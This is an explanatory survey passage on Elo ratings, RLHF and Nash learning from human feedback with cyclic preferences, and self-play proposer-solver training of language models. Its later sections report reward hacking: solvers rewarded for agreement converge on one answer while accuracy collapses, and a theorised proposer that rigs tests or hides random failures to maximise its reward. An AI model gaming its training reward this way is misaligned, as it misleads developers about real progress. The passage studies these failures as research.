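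Elo also works well when contests are mostly transitive. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes to play Hex, a game where players try to connect opposite sides of a board, and rated 2,800 saved versions. Until play was nearly perfect, the best rating rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in training computation, and a player with twice its opponent's computation won about two thirds of the time. Trends from small boards accurately predicted the results on larger ones. Such a regular pattern suggests that the ratings measured real differences in skill.

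The choice of rating method often makes little difference, even for language models. Before Liu and colleagues added copied prompts, their equilibrium ratings ranked only a few models differently from Elo, and only by one or two places. Every voting method that Lanctot and colleagues tried on the Atari results chose the same best agent as Elo.

In larger contests, voting methods can do better or worse than Elo. Lanctot and colleagues used about 28,000 human games of Diplomacy, a seven-player game of negotiation, to predict the order of finish in 3,000 others. Copeland's method, which counts how many rivals a player beats head to head, made fewer errors than Elo, while Borda's method, which gives points for each finishing position, made more. Maximal lotteries would have needed a table of about 2.8 billion entries for the 52,958 players.

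Jones's players all came from the same training method and differed mainly in size and training time, which makes a consistent ranking more likely. Elo is least reliable for agents trained to beat one particular opponent. The ring attacker, for example, beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, so no single rating can describe it.

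## Training on preferences that no reward function fits

Developers also use the mathematics behind Elo ratings to train language models. They ask people to choose the better of two responses to a prompt, use the choices to give each response a score, and train a model to produce responses with high scores. If people's preferences form a cycle, no set of scores can represent them. Some researchers therefore propose training the model towards the equilibrium of a game instead.

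### Fitting a reward and maximising it

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which each response y to a prompt has a reward r(y), and the probability that an annotator prefers y to y′ is

P(y ≻ y′) = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′)))

This is the Elo model on a different scale. A response whose reward is 1 higher than another's has a predicted 73% chance of winning the comparison. Developers train a network, the reward model, to predict r from the text so that it can also score new responses.

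The language model's policy π is its probability of giving each response. Once the reward model is fixed, the developer adjusts π to maximise

average reward under π − τ KL(π, π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model, usually the model before this stage of training. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and τ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Training now has an objective in the gradient sense, since one learner follows the gradient of one function. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method, skips the separate reward model but makes the same Bradley-Terry assumption.

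### Three annotators and no best response

Suppose three annotators rank three responses, A, B and C. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each annotator is consistent, but the majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle.

Each response wins one pairing by two to one and loses the other by the same margin. If the annotators compare every pair equally often, the fitted rewards are equal, as Elo ratings are in rock-paper-scissors. Every policy then earns the same average reward, so the best policy is the one with the smallest penalty, which is the unchanged reference model.

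Like Elo ratings, the fitted rewards depend on which pairs people compare. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) points out that RLHF can choose A, B or C depending on which of the three pairings is missing from the data.

The language model often writes the responses that annotators compare, so the mix of comparisons changes as the model learns. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) shows that the best-fitting reward depends on the policy that generated the data. A developer who refits the reward during training may therefore change the objective even if the annotators' preferences stay the same.

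### A game between two policies

Munos and colleagues propose keeping the pairwise preferences. They train a preference model, which reads two responses and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Two policies then compete, and each earns the probability that its response is the preferred one. The target is the policy with the highest win rate against its worst opponent:

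π* = arg max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

The two payoffs always add up to 1, so subtracting ½ from each gives a symmetric zero-sum game. The minimax theorem then guarantees a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, even if preferences are cyclic. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists "von Neumann winner" as another name for this policy. In the three-annotator example, the policy gives each response a third of the time.

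This approach, Nash learning from human feedback, has an objective in the target sense. Exploitability, which this literature calls the duality gap, measures the distance from the target. If a policy always answers A, an opponent that answers C wins 2/3 of comparisons, which is 1/6 more than the 1/2 expected in an even match. If both players always answer A, each could gain 1/6 by switching to C, so the gap is 1/3.

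Because the game is symmetric, one model can play both sides by competing against its own responses. This matters when each model has billions of parameters. But plain self-play would circle in this example, as it does in rock-paper-scissors, so most methods add a penalty for each player and change the first player's payoff to

P(π ≻ π′) − β KL(π, π_ref) + β KL(π′, π_ref)

The penalty makes the solution unique. Suppose there were two equilibrium policies. Equilibrium strategies in a two-player zero-sum game are interchangeable, so both would be best responses to the first. But the penalty curves each player's payoff so that it has a single maximum, so there is only one best response and the two policies must be the same.

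Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, give the equation that this policy satisfies. In terms of probabilities, π*(y) is proportional to

π_ref(y) × exp(P(y ≻ π*)/β)

where P(y ≻ π*) is how often people prefer y to a response from π*. Suppose the reference model answers A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, and β is 0.1. In the three-annotator example, the solution is about 63% A, 7% B and 30% C. RLHF with equal rewards would leave the model at 80%, 10% and 10%, while the game without a penalty has its equilibrium at a third each. The penalty therefore gives a unique solution, but generally not the solution of the original game.

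The penalty also helps training to settle, much as the extra terms in the circling game turned its circles into inward spirals. Munos and colleagues designed the Nash-MD algorithm, in which the model competes against a blend of its current policy and the reference model. They prove that the latest policy converges when the policy is a table of probabilities, so the developer doesn't need to store and average past versions. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves convergence for policies with adjustable parameters, which is closer to how language models work. It also finds that simple self-play may be unstable and proposes a more stable version.

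### How fast does training converge?

Chen, Zhou and colleagues remove the penalty in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (December 2025). They study exponential weights with optimistic updates, which use the latest payoffs to predict the next ones. After an initial period, the distance to an equilibrium of the original game shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. Cutting the duality gap tenfold therefore takes a fixed number of extra steps, whereas under the guarantees for earlier methods it multiplies the total number of steps by roughly 10 or 100.

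The proof assumes that some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability. A single response that loses to all the others violates this assumption, because no equilibrium would use it. A language model can produce endless gibberish of that kind. The initial period may also be very long. The bound on it contains the factor 1/ε⁶, where ε is the equilibrium probability of the least likely response. With 1,000 responses, ε is at most 1/1,000, so this factor is at least 10¹⁸.

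Chen and colleagues' analysis also assumes the preference probabilities are known. In practice, a learner has to discover them by sampling responses and asking for comparisons, which is hard when β is small. In the equation for π*, win rates can differ by up to 1, so the equilibrium can raise one response's probability relative to another's by a factor of up to exp(1/β). A response can therefore be important at equilibrium but so rare in the reference model that the learner never samples it.

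*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can cause INPO, a standard method that samples only from its current policy, to fail. In the paper's worst-case game with β = 0.01, INPO has at least a 90% chance of remaining far from equilibrium after 1.8 billion samples.

Their alternative adds a second policy, the explorer, which looks for responses where the comparisons so far leave the most uncertainty. It also adds a term that keeps each new policy close to the last. The number of samples needed no longer grows exponentially with 1/β, although the number of comparisons per round still grows with the cube of the round number. The guarantee requires a finite set of candidate policies that contains nearly every update the method needs.

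For language models, Nan and colleagues use DENPO, an approximation that needs less computation. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds of 20,000 prompts and repeated each experiment three times. The table shows average win rates on two chat benchmarks judged by language models. XPO is a version of DPO with added exploration.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 (GPT-4-Turbo as judge) | Arena-Hard |
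|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.6% | 36.4% |
| XPO | 40.8% | 45.3% |
| INPO, default step size | 45.8% | 50.8% |
| DENPO, default step size | 44.3% | 50.7% |
| INPO, step size eight times larger | 26.8% | 17.7% |
| DENPO, step size eight times larger | 47.9% | 55.1% |

At the default step size, DENPO did no better than INPO. Its advantage appeared with larger steps, which made INPO worse than the untrained model. INPO made gains at the default setting even though β was only 0.0025, which suggests that the worst-case game does not predict ordinary training well.

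These experiments probably provide no evidence about cyclic preferences. The judge during training was a model from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which fits Bradley-Terry rewards, and preferences that come from a single reward can't form a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and Nash learning choose the same response when preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model and the penalties shrink to zero. The gains therefore come from better optimisation rather than a better objective.

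### Taking turns instead of moving together

Pásztor and colleagues replace the simultaneous game with a sequential one, known as a Stackelberg game. A Leader gives a response, then a Follower sees it and tries to give one that people prefer to it. The Leader therefore looks for the response that does best against its strongest alternative. Without penalties, this game always has a solution in which neither player randomises.

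In the three-annotator example, the Follower answers A with C, C with B, and B with A. A user who keeps asking for another response will therefore see all three within three tries, whereas three independent draws from the Nash policy include the user's favourite only 70% of the time. But much of this advantage comes from not repeating responses, and a Nash policy that never repeated one would do equally well here.

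The researchers tested the idea on a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with a preference model they had fitted to human ratings. The Leader and a model trained with Nash-MD were evenly matched. The Follower's responses won 59% of comparisons against Nash-MD and 61% against the Leader responses they revised. The Nash-MD model won only 49% when it revised its own responses, so a second attempt doesn't automatically help.

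On a larger, 8-billion-parameter model, the Follower did better than the Leader on AlpacaEval but worse on IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys explicit instructions. Its IFEval accuracy was 62%, against 72% for the Leader and 67% for the untrained model. The untrained model also lost accuracy when asked to revise a response, so training may not have caused the Follower's lower score.

### Does a randomised policy serve users?

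Munos and colleagues argue that a mixture reflects a divided population better than a single response does. This is plausible when the groups are nearly equal, but the equilibrium probabilities need not match the groups' sizes. Suppose 45% of people rank the responses A, B, C, another 35% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 20% rank them C, A, B. The majority preferences still form a cycle. Without penalties, and with every pair compared equally often, the three methods choose differently:

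| Method | Policy | Users who get their favourite | Users who get their least favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Always B | 35% | 20% |
| Nash learning | A 60%, B 10%, C 30% | 36.5% | 36.5% |
| Stackelberg Leader | Always A | 45% | 35% |

The Nash policy gives B only 10% of the time, although 35% of people like B best, and it gives C more often than supporters of A or B would like. It has the best guarantee against a rival policy, but a user who asks one question isn't facing a rival. In this example, RLHF gives the fewest people their last choice, and the Leader gives the most people their first choice.

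Nash learning and RLHF can select different answers even when the preferences contain no cycle. In an example from Liu, Long and their co-authors, two annotators rank A first, B second and C third, while three rank C first, A second and B third. Nash learning selects C, which beats each of the others by three votes to two. RLHF selects A, which has the best average rank. A defender of reward models could reasonably prefer A, since nobody ranks it last and two annotators rank C last.

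Conditioning the model on which of the three groups a user belongs to would work better than any of these policies, because everyone could get their favourite. An ordinary reward function would also fit each group perfectly. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models' own choices, explaining their cycles as a mixture of several consistent orderings.

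Horwitz and colleagues instead object that an average win rate can't distinguish a response that half the population loves and the other half hates from one that everybody finds acceptable. They replace the average with a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes, and prove that self-play with one policy still works. In their experiments, the change improved safety without a statistically significant loss in overall win rate.

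### How common are real cycles?

Liu, Long and their co-authors give the strongest theoretical case against reward models. They require only that, of any two responses, the one the majority prefers gets the higher reward. They prove that when there are no ties, such a reward exists if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. They also show that with at least three annotators, the probability of a cycle among n responses approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows.

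A cycle among some responses may not matter, since another response may beat all of them. However, the paper also proves that the probability that one response beats all the others falls towards zero as the number of responses, n, grows. With three annotators, it falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n. When no response beats all the others, every Nash policy has to randomise.

Defenders of reward models can reasonably reply that, under the theorem's assumptions, a reward function fits the population as a whole perfectly, and the cycles come from asking only a few people. The theorem assumes that annotators draw their rankings independently from a Luce model, in which each response has a positive weight and each place in a ranking is filled with probabilities proportional to the weights of the remaining responses. The chance that an annotator ranks y above y′ is then y's weight divided by the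 sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley-Terry model, with the reward equal to the logarithm of the weight.

Suppose every ranking of three responses is equally likely, so the population has no preference between any two of them. Three annotators can give 216 combinations of rankings, and 12 of these, about 6%, produce a cycle. A developer who trained on such a cycle would be fitting random variation in the annotators' rankings.

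Real populations may contain opposed groups that produce lasting cycles, but it is unclear how often this happens in the data that developers use. Chen and colleagues cite a 1954 study as evidence of cycles in group preferences. Many modern datasets can't show how common such cycles are. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers, but over 95% must have come from a source that infers preferences from the scores of online comments. Each comment has a single score, so these preferences can't form a cycle even if the readers' opinions do.

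A reward function may fit a population's preferences even when individual labels form cycles. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 75% of the time, B to C 75% of the time and A to C 90% of the time. These rates fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, but if one annotator labels each pair, the three labels will form a cycle 11% of the time by chance.

Some researchers build artificial preference cycles to test their methods. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) does this by judging each pair of responses on a different quality, such as honesty or helpfulness. This shows how a cycle could arise if annotators switch criteria between comparisons, but not how often they switch.

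*Skywork-Reward-V2* treats cycles mainly as a data-quality problem. Its pipeline looks for inconsistent labels and near ties, then corrects them or gives them less weight. The paper reports 93% agreement on objective comparisons and 84% on subjective ones, against 81% and 76% for human annotation alone. The improvement suggests that many inconsistencies are errors, but the same procedure could also erase a real cycle that arises from combining the preferences of groups with different tastes. To tell real cycles from errors, researchers would need many annotators to compare the same three responses in all three pairings. Cycles due to chance would mostly disappear as the number of annotators grew, while real ones would remain.

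## Language models that set their own problems

RLHF and Nash learning depend on people's preferences, but some tasks need no human judge because a program can check the result. Since 2025, researchers have used such tasks to train language models by self-play. In game self-play, copies of a model play a zero-sum game, and the game's code determines the winner. In proposer-solver training, one model (or two copies of it) both writes problems and solves them. In both cases, developers mostly want the model to get better at mathematics, science and programming in general, but the training reward doesn't measure that general improvement.

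### Copies that play each other

SPIRAL, a system from 2025, trains a model on three text games: noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. A player earns 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Each training step has four parts:

1. The system picks a game, and one model plays both sides. On each turn, the model writes out its reasoning and then a move.
2. The game's code applies the moves and determines the winner.
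3. The system subtracts from each player's reward the recent average for that side of that game.
4. If the result is positive, a gradient step makes what the player wrote more likely. If it is negative, the step makes it less likely.

Subtracting each side's average result corrects for advantages such as moving first. If the first player averages 0.4, a win counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. A single average for both sides would always be zero, so *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the objective for one side at a time, treating the opponent's moves as fixed.

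### How far skill at games transfers

Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, ran SPIRAL's code on Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters. The model's score rose from 24% to 42% on the mathematics benchmark Minerva Math but fell from 50% to 45% on another, AMC-23. AMC-23 has only 40 questions, so the drop is two questions.

Feng and colleagues argue that rewarding a win rewards all of the winner's reasoning, including tricks that work only in that game. Their method uses GPT-4 to score how abstract the reasoning is and whether it develops during the game, then adjusts the reward to match. A model trained this way scored 60% on AMC-23. However, the training objective includes GPT-4's scores, so this result doesn't show what a model can learn from rewards for winning alone.

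In a larger test, Li and colleagues had a language model write 26 new games inside fixed templates, which kept it from altering the code that assigns rewards. A second model then programmed each game again from its description, and the researchers rejected any game on which the two versions disagreed. The models being trained first learned to imitate a larger model, Qwen3-32B, as it played against itself, and then trained by self-play. For comparison, other copies imitated Qwen3-32B as it solved ordinary reasoning problems. The table shows average scores on 13 reasoning benchmarks.

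| Model | Untrained | Imitating ordinary problem-solving | Imitating game play | Imitating game play, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5% | 60.8% | 62.5% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5% | 67.2% | 70.3% | 73.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1% | 53.7% | 47.9% | 48.8% |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3% | 61.8% | 65.1% | 65.4% |

Most of the improvement came from imitation, while self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points. When the researchers removed the larger model's written reasoning and kept only its moves, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 28.8%, well below its untrained score. The self-play figures depend on a new estimate of each game's average reward, which pools information across similar games. When they used SPIRAL's separate averages instead, self-play slightly lowered the scores of two of the four models.

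### Proposers and solvers

In proposer-solver training, the proposer's reward depends on the solve rate p, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang et al., 2025) describes the rewards of two early systems, Absolute Zero and R-Zero. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun et al., 2026) applies the idea to software, where the proposer plants bugs and the solver repairs them.

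| System | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | 1 − p, or 0 if no attempt succeeds | 1 for the answer that running the code gives |
| R-Zero | 1 − 2\|p − ½\|, minus a penalty for repeated questions | 1 for the most common answer among its own attempts |
| Self-play SWE-RL | 1 − 1.8p, but −0.8 if every attempt fails and −1 if the bug is invalid | 1 if all tests pass, otherwise −1 |

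All three systems favour problems that the solver can sometimes solve. R-Zero gives the highest reward for a solve rate of one half, while the other two give higher rewards for harder problems. Self-play SWE-RL estimates the solve rate from eight attempts, and its expected reward is highest when each attempt has about a one-in-four chance of success. The expected reward is lower for harder bugs because all eight attempts fail too often.

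Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, use a set-up modelled on Absolute Zero, in which the solver predicts what a Python program will print. One step works like this:

1. In the proposer role, the model writes a short program and an input for it.
2. A computer runs the program and records the output.
3. A filter decides whether the problem may enter the training pool.
4. In the solver role, the model makes 16 attempts at each of several problems from the pool, and each attempt earns a reward.
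5. The model makes eight more attempts at each newly proposed problem, and the proposer earns 1 − p.
6. A gradient step makes outputs more likely if they earned more than others in their group, and less likely if they earned less.

If all 16 attempts at a problem earn the same reward, the solver learns nothing from it. This resembles disengagement in coevolutionary algorithms.

In self-play SWE-RL, the proposer starts from a real code repository. It removes some code or undoes an old fix, chooses tests that the change breaks, and weakens them to hide the bug. Automatic checks confirm that the bug is real and that every changed file contributes to it. The solver receives the broken code and the original versions of the weakened tests, which show how the repaired program should behave. Some of its failed repairs become new bugs for it to solve.

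### A game with no potential and no resting point

Proposer-solver training has no exact potential in general. To see this, give the solver a skill s and the proposer's problem a difficulty d, and suppose the solve rate is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(d − s))

This is the Elo model on a different scale, with the problem as the opponent. The solver earns p, and the proposer earns 4p(1 − p), a smooth version of R-Zero's reward that peaks at 1 when p is one half.

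The solver's payoff rises with skill at the rate p(1 − p), and the proposer's payoff changes with difficulty at the rate 4p(1 − p)(2p − 1). By the symmetric-Jacobian test, the game has an exact potential only if difficulty affects the solver's rate exactly as much as skill affects the proposer's. At p = ½, these effects are 0 and ½, so the game has no exact potential. The first effect is 0 because the solver's rate is at its peak, where a small change in difficulty leaves it unchanged. The second is positive because a small gain in skill makes the problem too easy, which gives the proposer a reason to make it harder. The game has no weighted potential either, because no positive weights can make 0 and ½ equal.

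The game also has no resting point, because more skill always raises the solver's payoff. If both players follow their own gradients at the same learning rate, skill rises faster than difficulty when the solve rate p is below 5/8, and slower when p is above 5/8. The solve rate therefore settles at 5/8, while skill and difficulty both keep rising at about 0.23 per unit of time.

Even so, training has an objective in the progress sense, because skill never stops rising. The game also has an ordinal potential, 2s − |s − d|, which rises whenever the solver alone gains skill or the proposer alone moves the difficulty closer to the solver's skill. These are exactly the changes that raise the payoff of the player making them.

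Whether this is real progress depends on what skill and difficulty measure. In the disc game, an agent's angle rises forever while its behaviour repeats. A solver could likewise keep getting better at problems that have no value outside training.

### Problems that are hard for the wrong reason

Wei and colleagues argue that a capable enough proposer could get its maximum reward while the solver learns nothing useful. If the proposer writes the tests, it can write one that passes at random with whatever probability maximises its reward. Requiring tests to give repeatable results doesn't prevent this, because a test can calculate a random-looking result from the text of the solution. If the tests are fixed, the proposer can hide a random failure in the program and scramble the code so thoroughly that the solver can't find it. In each case, the solve rate no longer depends on skill, so the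 solver has no gradient to follow.

A less capable proposer can cause a milder problem, which Wei and colleagues call tunnel vision. If long multiplication is hard for the solver, the proposer can keep the solve rate on target just by adding digits. The solver may improve at multiplication for a while but learns nothing else. This could also happen in systems like Absolute Zero.

These arguments are theoretical, and Wei and colleagues note that even a very capable model may not find such strategies if it doesn't know how its training works. They conclude that developers shouldn't let the proposer fully optimise its reward, though they would let a chess or Go program do so. They recommend basing problems on varied real material and keeping the proposer close to its original instructions.

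Their experiments suggest that rewarding the proposer for difficulty matters little. Self-play raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. When the researchers replaced the proposer's reward with one that checked only whether each bug was valid, the results were almost as good. They suspect that a solve rate estimated from a few attempts is too noisy to teach the proposer much. The proposer's instructions made a clearer difference. When the prompt simply asked for bugs, the model made trivial one-line changes, and the solver learned less.

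### Which safeguards prevent collapse?

Pu and colleagues tested whether the rewards or the filter on new problems does more to keep training stable. The filter admitted a program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. The solver earned a reward either for predicting the true output or for agreeing with its other attempts at the same problem. To set the proposer's reward, they counted the solver's answer as correct if it matched either the true output or the proposer's claimed answer.

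They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Python and on a small artificial language in which every valid program outputs exactly one whole number. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

| Solver's reward | Answer used for the proposer's reward | Filter | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 14% | 53% |
| True output | True output | On | 71% | 61% |
| Agreement | True output | On | 67% | 63% |
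| Agreement | Proposer's claim | On | 67% | 60% |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| True output | Proposer's claim | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| Agreement | True output | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
| Agreement | Proposer's claim | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

With the filter on, the model improved even when the solver's reward did not depend on whether its answers were correct. Without the filter, every Python run collapsed, for one of two reasons. Solvers rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer every time. In about 200 steps, their reward approached its maximum while their accuracy on the training problems fell to nearly zero. Solvers rewarded for matching the true output failed because the pool filled with programs whose output varied from run to run or depended on details such as how Python displays decimals.

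Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward they tested prevents collapse without the filter. This is true for Python but too broad as a general claim. In the artificial language, solvers rewarded for the true output scored 50% and 58% without a filter, close to the untrained 53%. With only 150 test problems, these differences could be due to chance. Programs in this language can't have ambiguous outputs, so the language already excludes some of the problems the filter would remove.

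The study also reports that, paradoxically, solvers rewarded for agreement collapsed faster in Python when the proposer's reward used the true output. Pu and colleagues suggest that such a proposer writes cleaner problems, which makes agreement easier. In the artificial language, however, the run with the better-informed proposer ended with higher accuracy, at 38% against 18%.

The researchers then let a fraction of the invalid programs through the filter. With 5% let through, test accuracy hardly changed, but the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its true accuracy in training grew from 0.16 to 0.44, an early warning that a developer watching only the test score would have missed. Test accuracy was still 65% with 20% let through, but 0.4% with 40% let through.

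### Why training stalls without outside material

A strict filter doesn't guarantee lasting progress. Late in Pu and colleagues' most strictly filtered runs, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the pool, and learning stalled once the solver had exhausted the old problems.

R-Zero's questions also tend to become less varied during training. Yu and colleagues found that their variety, measured by distinct word pairs, fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. The measure later recovered, but mainly because the questions had become much longer. Their own system, R-Few, shows the proposer up to five human-written examples at a time and also trains the solver on human examples. Its question length and variety stayed stable.

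*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the proposer documents from a large collection of human writing. The proposer writes whole interactive environments, such as games, with a hint for each. Part of its reward is the difference between the solver's scores with and without the hint. This should discourage problems that are impossible or purely random, because a hint wouldn't help with them. But 60% of the reward depends only on how close the solve rate is to a target range of 40–60%, and a purely random problem can hit that range, so the safeguard is incomplete.

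The documents made the environments much more varied. By one measure of diversity, 100 environments generated with the documents were equivalent to 68 distinct ones, compared with 4 for 100 generated without them. At one point, the system without documents produced the same maze task 41 times in a row.

### Why external tests carry the evaluation

As in other self-play, the training rewards can't show whether any of these systems is improving. In the skill-and-difficulty model, the solve rate stays at 5/8 while skill rises without limit. If skill stopped at a ceiling, the solve rate would settle at one half, so steady improvement and stagnation would produce similar solve rates. Agreement rewards can even approach their maximum as accuracy collapses.

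Researchers therefore rely on benchmarks that play no part in training, but these can also be misleading. When Pu and colleagues' filter let through 40% of invalid programs, accuracy at predicting program outputs was almost zero, yet the average over a wider mix of tests was 33%, slightly above the starting 31%. When Liu and colleagues compared SPADE's components, they chose each version's best checkpoint using the same benchmarks they report. This probably inflates every version's scores and hides late declines, although they also publish the full curves.

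### Self-play or ordinary reinforcement learning?

Gains on external benchmarks don't show that self-play caused them, because a model might improve just as much through ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed set of checkable problems. Yu and colleagues compared several systems on nine benchmarks, but they took Absolute Zero's scores from another paper.

| Training | Human-written examples | Average, 4B model | Average, 8B model |
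|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41.9% | 49.9% |
| Absolute Zero | None | 46.9% | 52.8% |
| R-Zero | None | 48.2% | 53.7% |
| R-Few | About 11,600 | 50.7% | 56.7% |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 | 54.3% | 56.0% |

General-Reasoner, which trains on human-written questions without self-play, did best with the smaller model and slightly worse than R-Few with the larger one. On this evidence, self-play mainly reduces the need for human data.

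Wei and colleagues make a stronger case for self-play. Throughout training, their system outperformed a model trained by reinforcement learning on human-written issues and tests from the same repositories. It also outperformed a solver trained only on bugs saved from earlier self-play runs, and they attribute this second result to the changing supply of problems. But that solver also got no practice at planting bugs, which involves finding tests and working out what a program does, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

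SPADE raises the same difficulty. Its full version averaged 58.3% on eight benchmarks with a 30-billion-parameter model, compared with 50.2% for the untrained model and 53.0% for the best fixed set of environments in the main comparison. Liu and colleagues attribute the gain to environments that adapt to the solver. But SPADE also keeps a memory of earlier environments that the solver found hard, and without it the score was only 53.2%. Training on a fixed set written by GPT-5.5, also without a memory, gave 53.0%. Without the memory, then, the trained proposer did about as well as a stronger model that wrote all its problems in advance. This is an achievement for the smaller model, but not clear evidence that adapting the problems helps.

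A more direct test would be to record every problem from a successful run, then train a fresh copy of the model on those problems in the same order. The copy would also need to practise proposing problems, but it would not be trained to solve the ones it proposed. If it improved as much as the original, the benefit would come from the problems and the practice, not from matching each problem to the solver's current skill.
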